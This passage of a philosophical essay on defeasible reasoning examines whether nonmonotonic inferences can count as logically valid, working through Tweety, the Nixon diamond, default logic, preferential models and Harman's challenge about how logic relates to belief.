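# Defeasible Reasoning: Logical Validity or Justified Acceptance?

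## What is defeasible reasoning, and what is in dispute about it?

Defeasible reasoning is reasoning to conclusions that the premises support but do not guarantee. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and takes the conclusion back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Much everyday thinking works this way. Straßer (2025) points out in *Nonmonotonic Logic* that doctors also reason defeasibly when they diagnose, as do scientists when they interpret experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, such an argument is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". Logicians and philosophers agree that these arguments are not deductively valid, but disagree about what it means for them to be rationally compelling and about what it would take to show that a pattern of defeasible reasoning is a bad one.

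In the *Topics*, Aristotle studied reasoning from generalizations that hold only "for the most part". In the late 1940s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that a judge may find that no contract exists even though the facts meet the standard definition of one, because some further circumstance defeats the claim. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to perception, and John Pollock used it to build a general theory of reasons and their defeaters. Computer scientists came to the subject separately. In the 1960s John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to reason about actions, and found that such a program has to presume that most things stay as they were unless something changes them. By 1980 there were several formal logics for such inferences, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a special issue to them.

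### Deductive validity and monotonicity

An inference is deductively valid when its conclusion is true in every model where its premises are true. A model is a possible situation, described in enough detail to settle which of the sentences in question are true. For example, "All penguins are birds; Tweety is a penguin; so Tweety is a bird" is valid because no situation makes both premises true and the conclusion false.

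This property implies a second, that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a conclusion is true in every model of some premises, it is also true in every model of a longer list that includes them, because every model of the longer list is a model of the shorter one. A logic with this second property is monotonic, and one without it is nonmonotonic. In symbols, monotonicity means that if Σ ⊢ φ then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, where Σ and Σ′ are sets of premises, φ is a conclusion and ⊢ stands for "has as a consequence".

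From the premises "Tweety is a bird" and "birds normally fly", a reasoner who knows nothing else about Tweety concludes that Tweety flies. The second premise is a default, a rule that holds normally but has exceptions. Then the reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds, and that penguins normally do not fly. The two defaults now support opposite conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the usual way to settle the conflict is the specificity principle, under which the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds in general because penguins are one kind of bird. The reasoner now concludes that Tweety does not fly. Adding premises has removed the earlier conclusion, even though none of the original premises has turned out false.

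It is tempting to think that the news about the penguin made the first inference invalid. In the deductive sense it never was valid. Write the default as "every bird that is not abnormal flies", and consider two situations. In one, Tweety is a normal bird and flies. In the other, Tweety is an abnormal bird, a kiwi perhaps, and does not fly. "Tweety is a bird" is true in both situations. So is "every bird that is not abnormal flies", since that sentence makes no claim about abnormal birds. The conclusion, though, is false in the second situation. One such model is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow deductively, and the model was there before anyone mentioned penguins. (Some logics of defaults look only at the most normal models of the premises, and in those Tweety does fly.)

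A reasoner cannot practically avoid these difficulties by writing the exceptions into the rule, so that it covers every bird that is not a penguin, a kiwi, an ostrich and so on. The standard reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of laws of nature, is that the list would be impractically long and some of the exceptions are ones nobody has met or imagined yet. The reasoner would also have to establish that Tweety is none of these things before concluding that it flies, and people who hear "bird" and expect flight do not check this.

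### The Nixon diamond

Specificity settles Tweety's case, but it doesn't apply to the field's other standard example, the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group is a kind of the other. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, the philosopher John Horty (2002) writes the example in default logic, a system that Raymond Reiter published in 1980.

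A default theory has two parts, a set W of facts and a set D of defaults. Each default has the form (γ : θ) / τ, which means: if γ is known, and nothing known rules θ out, conclude τ. Let Q stand for "Nixon is a Quaker", R for "Nixon is a Republican" and P for "Nixon is a pacifist". Then

W = {Q, R}

D = {(Q : P) / P, (R : ¬P) / ¬P}

In words, if Nixon is a Quaker and nothing shows that he is not a pacifist, we conclude that he is a pacifist. If he is a Republican and nothing shows that he is a pacifist, we conclude that he is not.

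An extension is one coherent set of conclusions that the facts and defaults support. To test whether a set E is an extension, we start from W. At each stage we add whatever follows deductively from the sentences already there, along with the conclusion τ of any default whose γ is already there and whose θ is consistent with E, meaning that ¬θ is not in E. If the construction gives back exactly E, then E is an extension. Because the consistency check uses the finished set E rather than the sentences added so far, we can't simply compute an extension from this definition. We have to guess a set and then check it.

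For Nixon four guesses cover everything, because a set either contains P or lacks it, and either contains ¬P or lacks it.

The first guess is that E contains P and lacks ¬P. The Quaker default applies if Q is among the facts and ¬P is absent from E. Both conditions hold, so P is added. The Republican default requires R, which is also among the facts, but it is blocked because it requires P to be absent from E. The construction ends with Q, R, P and whatever follows from them. This set contains P and lacks ¬P, as guessed, so it is an extension, E₁.

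If we instead guess that E contains ¬P and not P, the Republican default applies and the Quaker default does not. This gives a second extension, E₂, consisting of Q, R, ¬P and their consequences.

If E instead contains neither P nor ¬P, nothing in E blocks either default. Both apply, and the construction yields a set containing both P and ¬P, which is not E. If E contains both, it contradicts the condition of each default, so neither applies. The construction then yields only the consequences of Q and R, which is not E either. The theory therefore has exactly two extensions.

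Plain default logic treats the penguin in the same way. If D contains the bird default and the penguin default in this simple form, and the facts are that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, there are again two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety does not. The reasoner has to add the preference for the more specific rule.

Horty considers three policies for deciding what to conclude about Nixon. The first is to pick one extension and adopt all of it. Horty grants that people often do this, but different people may pick differently, and so may one person on different days, which means the policy does not define a single set of consequences. The second is to accept whatever appears in at least one extension. This does define a single set, but a peculiar one. It contains both P and ¬P, yet not "P and ¬P", because no extension contains that. These two policies are credulous.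 The third is skeptical and accepts only what every extension contains, so its conclusions hold however the conflict is resolved. A reasoner who follows it believes that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, but has no view on whether he is a pacifist.

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) rejects the view, held by some writers, that the choice between the two attitudes is a matter of taste. If one friend says that it is raining, and another, equally reliable, says that it is a fine sunny day, a person who says "I have no better reason for rain than against it, but I choose to believe in rain" is being irrational. Defenders of credulous reasoning had objected to Pollock that an agent with decisions to make is better off doing something than nothing. Pollock agrees about some decisions, such as choosing at random between two equally good picnic sites. But if the evidence for two diseases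 is evenly balanced, and treating the wrong one would do serious harm, a doctor who picks a diagnosis by coin toss and treats it is dangerous. Going to either picnic site is better than staying at home, whereas doing nothing is better than either treatment, and an agent who had already resolved its ignorance at random could no longer tell the two cases apart. Pollock would therefore have the agent record that the evidence is balanced, and decide what to do about it in a separate piece of reasoning.

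That is a strong argument about belief, but the credulous extensions are still useful, because before choosing a position it helps to know which ones a rational person could hold. Horty and his critics disagree only about skeptical conclusions.

### Arguments, defeaters and status

Reiter's extensions are sets of sentences, with no record of how the reasoner reached them. Another family of systems works with arguments, which are chains or trees of inference steps from premises to a conclusion. *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader by Prakken (2025), explains that these systems are nonmonotonic because new information can make new counterarguments possible, although the existing arguments remain available. After we learn that Tweety is a penguin, "Tweety flies because it is a bird" is still an argument, but there is now a stronger argument against it.

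Pollock distinguishes two ways of defeating a defeasible argument, using an example that has become standard. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a report from the person who painted the object that they painted it white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. Suppose the object is lit by red lamps, which can make things look red when they are not. This is a reason to stop relying on how the object looks, but not a reason to think it is some other colour, since red things also look red under red lamps. Someone who learns only about the lamps therefore ends up with no opinion about the object's colour.

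One can also attack an argument by denying one of its premises, for example that Tweety is a bird. This works against any argument, and it is the only attack that works against a deductive one, because anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion.

A conflict between two arguments does not show which is better. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002), Prakken holds that one argument defeats another when the two conflict and the second is not preferred over the first. The arguments about Nixon are equally strong, so each defeats the other. The penguin argument is preferred over the bird argument, so it defeats the bird argument and is not defeated by it. The grounds for preferring an argument vary with the subject. They include specificity and the reliability of a witness, and in law a higher-ranking or later statute may take precedence.

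Defeat is a relation between two arguments, but whether to accept an argument depends on all the arguments, so these systems also give each argument a status. A justified argument wins the dispute, an overruled argument loses it, and a defensible argument leaves it undecided.

A dispute in Prakken's course reader shows arguments moving between these statuses without either speaker withdrawing a premise. Two people argue over whether a newspaper may publish a report about a politician's health. The first cites the principle that nobody may publish information about a person's private life against that person's will. This argument is justified because nobody has objected yet. The second replies that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the illness might affect the minister's work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The first speaker accepts all of this, including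 the principle. The two arguments now conflict and there is no ground for preferring either, so both are defensible. Then the first speaker adds that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that the privacy principle takes priority in such cases. This is a ground for preferring the first argument, so it is justified again and the second is overruled.

In this vocabulary, a skeptical reasoner accepts only the conclusions of justified arguments. Both arguments about Nixon are defensible, which matches the result from the two extensions.

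### Validity or acceptance

The status of arguments is harder to settle in larger groups. Most nonmonotonic logics accept reinstatement, in which a defeated argument recovers when a third argument defeats its attacker. Many also accept floating conclusions, which every extension supports, but by different and conflicting arguments. Horty criticized both. *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001) raises problems for two then-recent systems designed largely for legal reasoning, one by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor and the other by Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni. The 2002 paper deals with floating conclusions.

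Horty's method is to describe a concrete case that fits the pattern and ask whether a sensible person could accept the premises and still decline the conclusion. Prakken quotes him as calling this "the only method that I know of in this area", an area with no formal semantics to appeal to. A counterexample has to be a case in which following the pattern would mean accepting something that the information then available does not warrant. A Tweety who cannot fly is not a counterexample, since Horty is explicit that any defeasible conclusion might turn out false and that this is no objection to drawing it. He claims only that a skeptical reasoner can coherently withhold judgment on floating conclusions. That is enough if the pattern is a candidate for validity, because a principle of logic covers every instance of its form, so a single case where a reasoner may reasonably decline the conclusion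 tells against it.

Prakken's reply is mostly about the examples themselves, but at the end, in what he calls "speculative remarks", he turns to the standard by which Horty judges them. On his reading, Horty takes nonmonotonic logic to be essentially another kind of logic, in which the acceptability of a reasoning pattern depends solely on the meaning of the logical operators. Prakken's alternative starts from the fact, illustrated by Tweety, that the conclusions of defeasible reasoning are not true in all models of the premises. One may then accept that defeasible reasoning is logically invalid and treat its patterns as principles of justified acceptance. Such a principle is a criterion for when a reasoner may accept a statement on the basis of a theory that does not entail it. Prakken calls defeasible reasoning "quick and dirty", a phrase he takes from the logician Karl Schlechta, and says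 that a theory of it can at best offer heuristics, "and heuristics are not invalidated by single counterexamples".

The starting point of Prakken's argument is secure, but it establishes only that the patterns lack deductive validity, which Horty never claimed for them. There might still be a weaker standard that a pattern fails unless every instance meets it. If so, one bad instance would count against a pattern, as Horty supposes.

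Prakken says his remarks partly repeat the handbook chapter *Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken and Vreeswijk, 2002), agree to some extent with Ronald Loui's work on reasoning with limited resources (1998) and unpublished notes by Schlechta (2000), and perhaps go back to Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Half of the idea is no longer labelled speculative. The 2025 course reader states flatly that the semantics of argumentation systems deals with the justification for accepting a proposition as true, while the semantics of standard logic deals with truth. Concluding that the patterns are therefore heuristics is a further step.

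Prakken and Horty were closer in their views than their papers make them look. Prakken thought that Horty came very close to sharing his position towards the end of the 2002 article. There Horty discusses the suggestion, which he finds intriguing, that what a reasoner should conclude depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. He points out that a nonmonotonic logic would then have to grade statements by how firmly the premises support them, whereas a logic traditionally sorts statements into those that follow from the premises and those that do not.

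## Can a defeasible inference be logically valid?

Nobody in this dispute thinks that "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies" is deductively valid. To call it valid in some other sense, one needs a standard precise enough that an inference can fail it. Logicians found one in the late 1980s by slightly changing the definition of deductive validity.

### Preferred models

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed in 1987 that a reasoner regards some possible situations as more normal than others, and that B follows from A if B is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor developed this idea into a general theory in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). They write the relation as A |∼ B, read "if A, normally B". To test a deductive inference we check every model of the premise, but to test A |∼ B we check only the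 most normal ones, called the preferred models.

Suppose Tweety is a bird, and we want to know only whether it is a penguin and whether it flies. The table arranges the four possible situations in levels, with the most normal at level 0.

| Tweety resembles | Penguin? | Flies? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a robin | no | yes | 0 |
| a kiwi | no | no | 1 |
| an ordinary penguin | yes | no | 1 |
| a flying penguin | yes | yes | 2 |

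If we know only that Tweety is a bird, all four situations are possible. The robin is the most normal, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, that rules out the robin and the kiwi. The ordering has not changed, and it ranks the ordinary penguin as more normal than the flying one, so we now conclude that Tweety does not fly.

Plain default logic left the penguin case undecided until the reasoner added a preference for the more specific rule. Preferred models settle it without that addition. In any ordering where birds normally fly, penguins normally do not, and all penguins are birds, no penguin is among the most normal birds. If one were, no other penguin would be more normal, since penguins are birds. It would then be among the most normal penguins and so would not fly, but the most normal birds all fly. It follows that birds are normally not penguins,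 which was not among the premises. The Nixon diamond stays undecided, as a skeptical reasoner would want, because some orderings that respect both defaults make a pacifist Nixon more normal and others make a non-pacifist Nixon more normal.

Deductive validity is the special case of |∼ in which the reasoner regards no situation as more normal than any other. Every model of the premise is then a preferred model, so a conclusion that holds in all the preferred models holds in all the models. This seems to me the best reason for calling |∼ a relation of logical consequence, since it differs from the ordinary relation only in ranking situations by normality.

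### The rules of defeasible consequence

In 1985 the logician Dov Gabbay asked what conditions a relation has to meet to deserve the name of a logic, if monotonicity is not one of them. He proposed three:

- Reflexivity: A |∼ A. Someone who learns A may conclude A.
- Cut: if A |∼ B and A ∧ B |∼ C, then A |∼ C. Whatever we could conclude with the help of an expected fact, we can conclude before we have confirmed that fact.
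- Cautious monotony: if A |∼ B and A |∼ C, then A ∧ B |∼ C. Learning something that we already expected does not remove any of our other conclusions.

Kraus and colleagues defend Cut and cautious monotony with a racehorse called Fireball. If we expect rain tonight, and Fireball normally wins after rain, we should expect Fireball to win. That is Cut. If we expect rain and also expect Fireball to win, we should go on expecting Fireball to win once the rain has started, which is cautious monotony. Together the two rules mean that our beliefs do not change when an expected fact turns out to be true. (Both rules can fail if "normally" means "with a probability above some threshold".)

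These conditions exclude some well-known systems. Skeptical reasoning in Reiter's default logic violates cautious monotony, as shown by an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-monotonic logic, which could be put into words as follows. We presume that Ann is in the office. We also have an odd default: if Ann is in the office or at home, presume that she is not in the office. With no facts to start from, only the first presumption can apply, so there is one extension, in which Ann is in the office. It follows deductively that she is in the office or at home. If we add that statement to the facts, the odd default can apply straight away and block the other one, which produces a second extension in which Ann is not in the office. A skeptical reasoner then no longer concludes that she is there, even though the only new premise is something the reasoner already believed.

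Kraus and colleagues add three more rules. Logically equivalent premises have the same consequences. Whatever follows deductively from a conclusion is also a conclusion. And if C normally holds given A, and normally holds given B, then it normally holds given "A or B". For example, if the party would be great with John there, and great with Cathy there, we should expect a great party when we hear that at least one of them is coming. Kraus and colleagues call a relation that obeys all six rules preferential.

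Their representation theorem is that a relation is preferential if and only if some ordering of situations generates it. Half of the proof consists of checking that every ordering obeys the rules. For cautious monotony, suppose that B and C are both true in all the most normal A-situations, and take any situation s that is among the most normal of those where A and B are true. If some A-situation were more normal than s, then one of the most normal A-situations would be more normal than s. But B is true in that situation too, so s would not have been among the most normal situations where A and B are true. Hence s is one of the most normal A-situations, and C is true in it. (The argument needs there to be a most normal situation rather than an endless series of ever more normal ones, and the definition of a model includes this requirement.)

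The other half starts from a reasoner who obeys the six rules and builds an ordering from that reasoner's conclusions. If the reasoner would conclude A on learning only that A or B is true, then A counts as at least as ordinary as B. Kraus and colleagues prove that these comparisons yield an ordering that reproduces exactly the reasoner's conclusions. The same situation may have to appear at several places in the ordering, which Shoham had not allowed.

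This does for defeasible reasoning much of what a completeness theorem does for deductive logic. If someone proposes another rule of the same kind, we can either derive it from the six or find an ordering in which it fails. One such rule is that if A |∼ B and B |∼ C, then A |∼ C. Penguins are birds and birds normally fly, so by this rule penguins normally fly. The table gives an ordering in which both premises hold and the conclusion fails. Here, at least, one counterexample is enough to refute a pattern of defeasible reasoning, as Horty assumed.

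The rules also let us infer one default from others. If birds normally fly and birds normally have feathers, then feathered birds normally fly. This inference is valid in the ordinary sense because its conclusion holds in every ordering in which its premises hold, so adding more defaults never removes the conclusion. A logic of defaults can therefore be monotonic when we infer defaults from other defaults, even though it is nonmonotonic when we infer whether a particular bird, such as Tweety, flies.

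Further support comes from logicians reaching the same six rules by other routes. According to the Stanford entry (revised November 2024), one can get them by measuring how possible a statement is, by grading how surprised we would be if it were true, or by reading "normally" as "with a probability as close to 1 as you like". Straßer (2025) groups nonmonotonic logics into those that work with arguments, accumulate consistent information, or work with models, and shows how to translate between them. So the six rules are not just a product of Shoham's definition. Still, Kraus and colleagues do not claim that their models explain why anyone should obey the rules. Their main interest is the rules, and they regard the models "only as a technical tool" for studying them.

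### Rules that remain in dispute

Suppose all we know is that birds normally fly, and we see a green bird. Most people would expect it to fly, but this does not follow from the six rules. In some orderings, none of the most normal birds is green, and green birds are unusual in other ways as well. A seventh rule, rational monotony, deals with most such cases:

If A |∼ C, and it is not the case that A |∼ ¬B, then A ∧ B |∼ C.

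In words, new information should remove a conclusion only if we had expected that information to be false. We had not expected the bird to be some colour other than green, so learning that it is green should not affect our belief that it flies. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), argue that every reasonable way of drawing defeasible conclusions obeys this rule. They also prove a second representation theorem, which states that the relations that obey all seven rules are exactly those that come from ranked orderings, in which every situation has a level, as in the table. In more general orderings, two situations may not be comparable.

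*Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024) describes a case in which we believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Then we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Verdi may be French or Bizet may be Italian, so we give up our beliefs about both, but we still think that Satie is French. We also stop ruling out that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, because all three may be French. By rational monotony, we would therefore still conclude that Satie is French if we went on to learn that he and Verdi are compatriots. But all three composers would then share a nationality, which might be Italian, so it seems reasonable to suspend judgment about Satie.

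The counterexample works only if some situations can't be compared for normality. If all three composers are Italian, we were wrong about Bizet and Satie. If only Verdi and Bizet are Italian, we were wrong only about Bizet, which is more normal. If all three are French, we were wrong only about Verdi, and it is not obvious how to compare a mistake about Verdi with mistakes about the others. Someone who counts mistakes will consider one mistake more normal than two and conclude that Satie is French, as rational monotony requires. Someone who sees no point in counting will treat "all French" and "all Italian" as incomparable and draw no conclusion. I don't think either person has misunderstood the word "normally". So rational monotony looks like a feature of one style of reasoning, not a law for all of them, and the Stanford entry likewise concludes that the rule is not desirable in every application.

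Logicians also disagree about contraposition, the rule that leads from "if A, normally B" to "if not B, normally not A". Kraus and colleagues reject it because, together with two of their rules, it implies monotonicity. For example, birds normally fly, so by contraposition things that do not fly are normally not birds. Whatever is not a bird is not a penguin, so things that do not fly are normally not penguins. By contraposition again, penguins normally fly. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, treat contraposition as a basic principle of defeasible reasoning, alongside three rules they consider uncontroversial. A theory that keeps contraposition has to block another step to avoid the conclusion about penguins, such as the step from "not a bird" to "not a penguin". Rott (2004), in *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation*,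 goes further and argues that several of the most widely accepted principles fail for commonsense reasoning, for a reason related to a known problem in the theory of rational choice.

Most of the field treats Reflexivity, Cut and Cautious Monotony as the core conditions on defeasible consequence and Rational Monotony as optional, though a minority would choose a different set.

### Validity as a change in expectations

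The logician Frank Veltman offered another notion of validity in *Defaults in Update Semantics* (1996). On his view, we know what a sentence means when we know how it changes the information of a person who accepts it. He represents that information as the set of situations the person still considers possible and an ordering of situations by how well they fit the person's expectations.

"It is not raining" removes the rainy situations from the set and leaves the ordering unchanged. "It normally rains" changes only the ordering, so that a dry situation is no longer at least as expected as a rainy one. "Presumably it is raining" changes neither. It is a test that the person's information passes if it is raining in all the most expected situations that are still possible.

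An argument is valid in this sense if accepting its premises in order, starting with no information or expectations, leaves a person with information that already supports the conclusion. Accepting the conclusion would then change nothing. "It normally rains, so presumably it is raining" is valid because, after the premise, the most expected situations are rainy and nothing has ruled them out. Adding "It is not raining" as a second premise makes the argument invalid, because it rules out the rainy situations and the most expected ones that remain are dry. The person still accepts that it normally rains, because the ordering of situations by expectedness has not changed, and can still apply the default on other days.

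Conditional defaults such as "if something is a bird, it normally flies" need additional formal structure. Veltman gives each condition its own ordering, one for birds and another for penguins, and gives precedence to the more specific default when two conflict.

Two features of this account bear on the dispute. First, the ordering starts out empty and the premises build it up, whereas in the theory of Kraus and colleagues the ordering is there from the start. Second, Veltman's valid argument concludes "presumably it is raining", which is a claim about what the person's information supports. That claim was in order even if the person then looks out of the window and sees a dry street. These features allow his arguments to be valid purely because of their form, but his logic does not cover the step from "presumably it is raining" to believing that it is raining, or to carrying an umbrella.

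### Is the disagreement about a word?

Prakken argues that defeasible reasoning is invalid because its conclusions are not true in all models of the premises. The kiwi in the table supports his argument, and it remains a model of "Tweety is a bird" even if we choose to consider only the robin.

A defender of preferred models might answer that logicians always leave some models out. Kraus and colleagues do this before they introduce any ordering. They may, for instance, consider only situations in which all penguins are birds, so the inference from "Tweety is a penguin" to "Tweety is a bird" holds in all of them. The defender could argue that if logicians can leave out penguins that are not birds, they can also leave out kiwis.

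A consequence relation can exclude cases where penguins are not birds and stay monotonic, because it excludes them whatever the premises. But whether we may ignore the possibility that Tweety is a kiwi depends on the premises. We ignore it when we know only that Tweety is a bird, and have to consider it again when we learn that Tweety does not fly. This is why |∼ is not monotonic, and why true premises can lead to a false conclusion. The Stanford entry accepts this, describing truth preservation as the norm for monotonic logics and the aim of nonmonotonic logics as conclusions that hold plausibly, probably or typically.

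How much assurance remains depends on how situations are ordered by normality. The models of Kraus and colleagues do not identify an actual situation, so the definition does not require the world to be normal, even most of the time. A reasoner could put the flying penguin at level 0 and the robin at level 2 and still obey all seven rules. This reasoner would conclude that birds are normally penguins and that penguins normally fly, and both inferences would be valid in Shoham's sense.

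The dispute over the word "valid" is partly verbal, since Prakken and his opponents agree about every fact concerning the four situations in the table. Using two terms, "deductively valid" and "valid relative to an ordering", would settle that part. But a deductively valid argument is still good for someone who knows more than its premises, whereas Lehmann and Magidor read A |∼ B as describing what a person would conclude if A were the information the person had about the true state of the world. "Birds normally fly, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies" is therefore a correct form of argument only if we know nothing else that matters, and whether that condition holds is a fact about us, not about the form of the sentences.

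### Where does the ordering come from?

Once we have an ordering, whether B follows from A is as much a question of form as anything in deductive logic, and two people who share an ordering can settle their disagreements by checking. The remaining difference is that the ordering does not come from the form of the sentences. If we replace "bird" with "penguin" in "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies", a good defeasible inference becomes a bad one. A deductively valid argument stays valid however we consistently replace its non-logical words.

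We usually cannot calculate the whole ordering from the defaults we accept, because they leave part of it open. In the table, the two defaults, that birds normally fly and that penguins normally do not, require the robin to be more normal than the other three and the ordinary penguin to be more normal than the flying one. They do not determine how the kiwi compares with the penguins. Suppose we learn that Tweety is a bird that does not fly. If the kiwi is more normal than the ordinary penguin, we conclude that Tweety is not a penguin. If it is less normal, we conclude that Tweety is a penguin. If the two are equally normal, as in the table, we conclude neither. Both defaults hold in all three orderings.

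Lehmann and Magidor reject the option of accepting only what holds in every ordering that respects the defaults. They consider it too weak, because "birds normally fly" would not even imply that green birds normally fly. Considering only ranked orderings does not help, because it gives exactly the same conclusions. They instead propose rational closure, which puts every situation at the most normal level that the defaults allow. This method produces the levels in the table. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes it as the basic form of entailment from a set of defaults, though "certainly not the only acceptable" one.

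Suppose we add the default that birds normally have wings. Rational closure does not settle whether penguins normally have wings. A penguin that does not fly is already at level 1 because it breaks the default that birds fly, and breaking the default about wings as well does not move it further down. Logicians call this the drowning problem. In 1995 Lehmann published an alternative, lexicographic closure, which also counts how many defaults a situation breaks. A penguin with wings breaks fewer defaults than one without, so we conclude that penguins normally have wings.

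Methods that weigh broken defaults can also disagree with each other. Suppose that "penguins are birds" is only a default, and that we hear of a penguin without wings. If it is a flightless bird, it breaks two defaults about birds, that they fly and that they have wings. If it is not a bird, it breaks one default, that penguins are birds, which is more specific. In lexicographic closure, a specific default outweighs any number of general ones, so we conclude that the animal is a bird. The Stanford entry compares this with a method based on maximum entropy that Goldszmidt and colleagues published in 1993, which adds up weighted violations. By that method the two general violations balance the specific one, and we draw no conclusion. Both methods are exact, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "normally" would decide between them.

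Lehmann and Magidor take a position very near to Prakken's about their own project, though they were writing against colleagues who had come to doubt that a purely logical analysis could ever be satisfactory. They write that the question of what a set of defaults entails has "probably no unique answer good for everyone in every situation", and that the right answer may differ from one domain of knowledge to another. They defend as logic the claim that any acceptable answer must obey the seven rules, but they leave open which acceptable answer a reasoner should use.

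If the defaults do not settle the ordering, the rest has to come from the reasoner. David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors made this explicit in 1991: B follows from A, for a given person, if revising that person's beliefs to include A would result in a belief that B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning notes that each state of belief then has its own relation of defeasible consequence. Gärdenfors embraces this in *The Role of Expectations in Reasoning*. He observes that logicians traditionally take an argument's validity to depend only on the logical structure of its sentences, and argues that in practical reasoning expectations matter too. On his account, two people with different expectations can start from the same premise, make no logical mistake, and reach opposite conclusions about whether Tweety flies.

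## Does a logic tell anyone what to believe?

Gärdenfors, like Lehmann and Magidor, assumes that a theory of what follows from what is also, at least in part, a theory of what people believe or should believe. The philosopher David Israel attacked this assumption in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?* (1980), when the first nonmonotonic logics had just appeared.

### Israel's objection

Israel admired the technical work but thought its motivation rested on confusing proof theory, the study of what we can derive by given rules, with epistemology, the study of what we have good reason to believe. *Real Rules of Inference* (Loui 1986) quotes the main passage, in which Israel maintains that deductive logic is the only logic there is, and that it does not have the central role in forming and revising beliefs that the researchers had given it. He advised them to read philosophers of science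 and epistemologists.

Israel's example is modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and "if p then q" to q. Textbooks call it a rule of inference, but it does not instruct you to believe q whenever you believe p and "if p then q". Israel calls doing so "one lousy policy", because you may have overwhelmingly good reasons to reject q.

Suppose Maria believes that the library is open, because its website lists today's hours, and that if the library is open, its lights are on. She walks past and finds the building dark. If she believed whatever follows from her beliefs, she would now believe that the lights are on. The sensible thing is to give up a premise instead. Perhaps the library closed early, or perhaps it is open during a power cut. Modus ponens is still valid, since the premises can't both be true when the conclusion is false, and that is why she has to give one up. But the rule doesn't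 determine which one. To decide that, she has to weigh how often the website is out of date against how often the power fails, which is not part of deductive logic.

Loui adds a case in which nothing counts against q. Suppose a person accepts every statement with a probability of at least 0.9. Let p have a probability of 0.91, and let "if p then q", understood as "not p, or q", have the same. Each premise has a 0.09 chance of being false, and these chances can add up to 0.18, so the probability of q can be as low as 0.82. The person would then accept both premises but have no grounds for accepting the conclusion.

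### Implication and change of view

In *Logic and Reasoning*, Gilbert Harman (1984) accounts for such cases by separating implication from reasoning. Implication is a relation between statements that holds or fails whatever anybody thinks. Reasoning is the process by which people revise their beliefs, sometimes dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. Modus ponens is a principle about implication and has no exceptions. Harman argues that any matching principle about belief would hold only when other things are equal.

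Absurd conclusions like Maria's are one reason for this, and the limits of memory are another. Anyone who can add believes, in a sense, endlessly many sums, for instance that 10,002 is one more than 10,001. These beliefs are implicit and need no extra memory, but a person who tried to form each one explicitly would fill their memory with trivia and have no room for anything else. So even when a conclusion follows from our beliefs and conflicts with none of them, there may be no point in believing it explicitly.

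Israel and Harman are talking about deductive rules here. As a policy for forming beliefs, modus ponens has exceptions, and new information can make a person withdraw a conclusion drawn with it. If that made a pattern a heuristic, modus ponens would be one too. Loui comes close to accepting that it is one, since he holds that our confidence in the familiar deductive rules as guides to acceptance must rest on their record in the history of human reasoning.

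Someone who hears that Tweety is a penguin can reject the conclusion that Tweety flies and keep every premise, whereas Maria cannot reject her conclusion without giving up a premise. But this difference is only that the inference about Tweety is not deductively valid, which nobody disputed, and Israel's objection to the policy adds nothing to that point.

Harman admits to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special connection with reasoning, and most of his paper recounts a theory of his that failed. Its central idea was that implications matter to reasoning because they can explain. On this theory, we accept a conclusion when we see why it has to be true, and we see this best in steps that we grasp immediately, such as modus ponens. For logic to have a special place, all such immediate steps had to be logical ones. But "Today is Friday, so tomorrow is Saturday" is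 just as obvious as modus ponens, and it is unclear whether it belongs to logic or to our knowledge of the calendar. Harman decided that his claim about immediate steps was too strong, because some obvious implications do not count as logical by his own criterion. Much later, in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, he wrote that probability theory and decision theory are not theories of the reasoning process either.

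### Principles that might connect validity to belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* discusses this problem under the name of Harman's challenge. In 2004 the philosopher John MacFarlane gave the challenge a more exact form by asking which principles, if any, lead from a fact about validity to a claim about what people ought to believe. Philosophers call these bridge principles. The simplest is the policy that Israel rejected:

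*If some premises entail q, and you believe the premises, you ought to believe q.*

Maria is a counterexample. We can repair the principle by letting the "ought" govern the whole combination of beliefs:

*If some premises entail q, you ought either to believe q or to give up at least one of the premises.*

Maria satisfies this when she stops believing that the library is open. But the principle runs into Harman's point about trivia. It also makes anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic blameworthy for not believing every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. A weaker principle avoids both difficulties because it never requires a new belief:

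*If some premises entail q, you ought not to believe all the premises and disbelieve q.*

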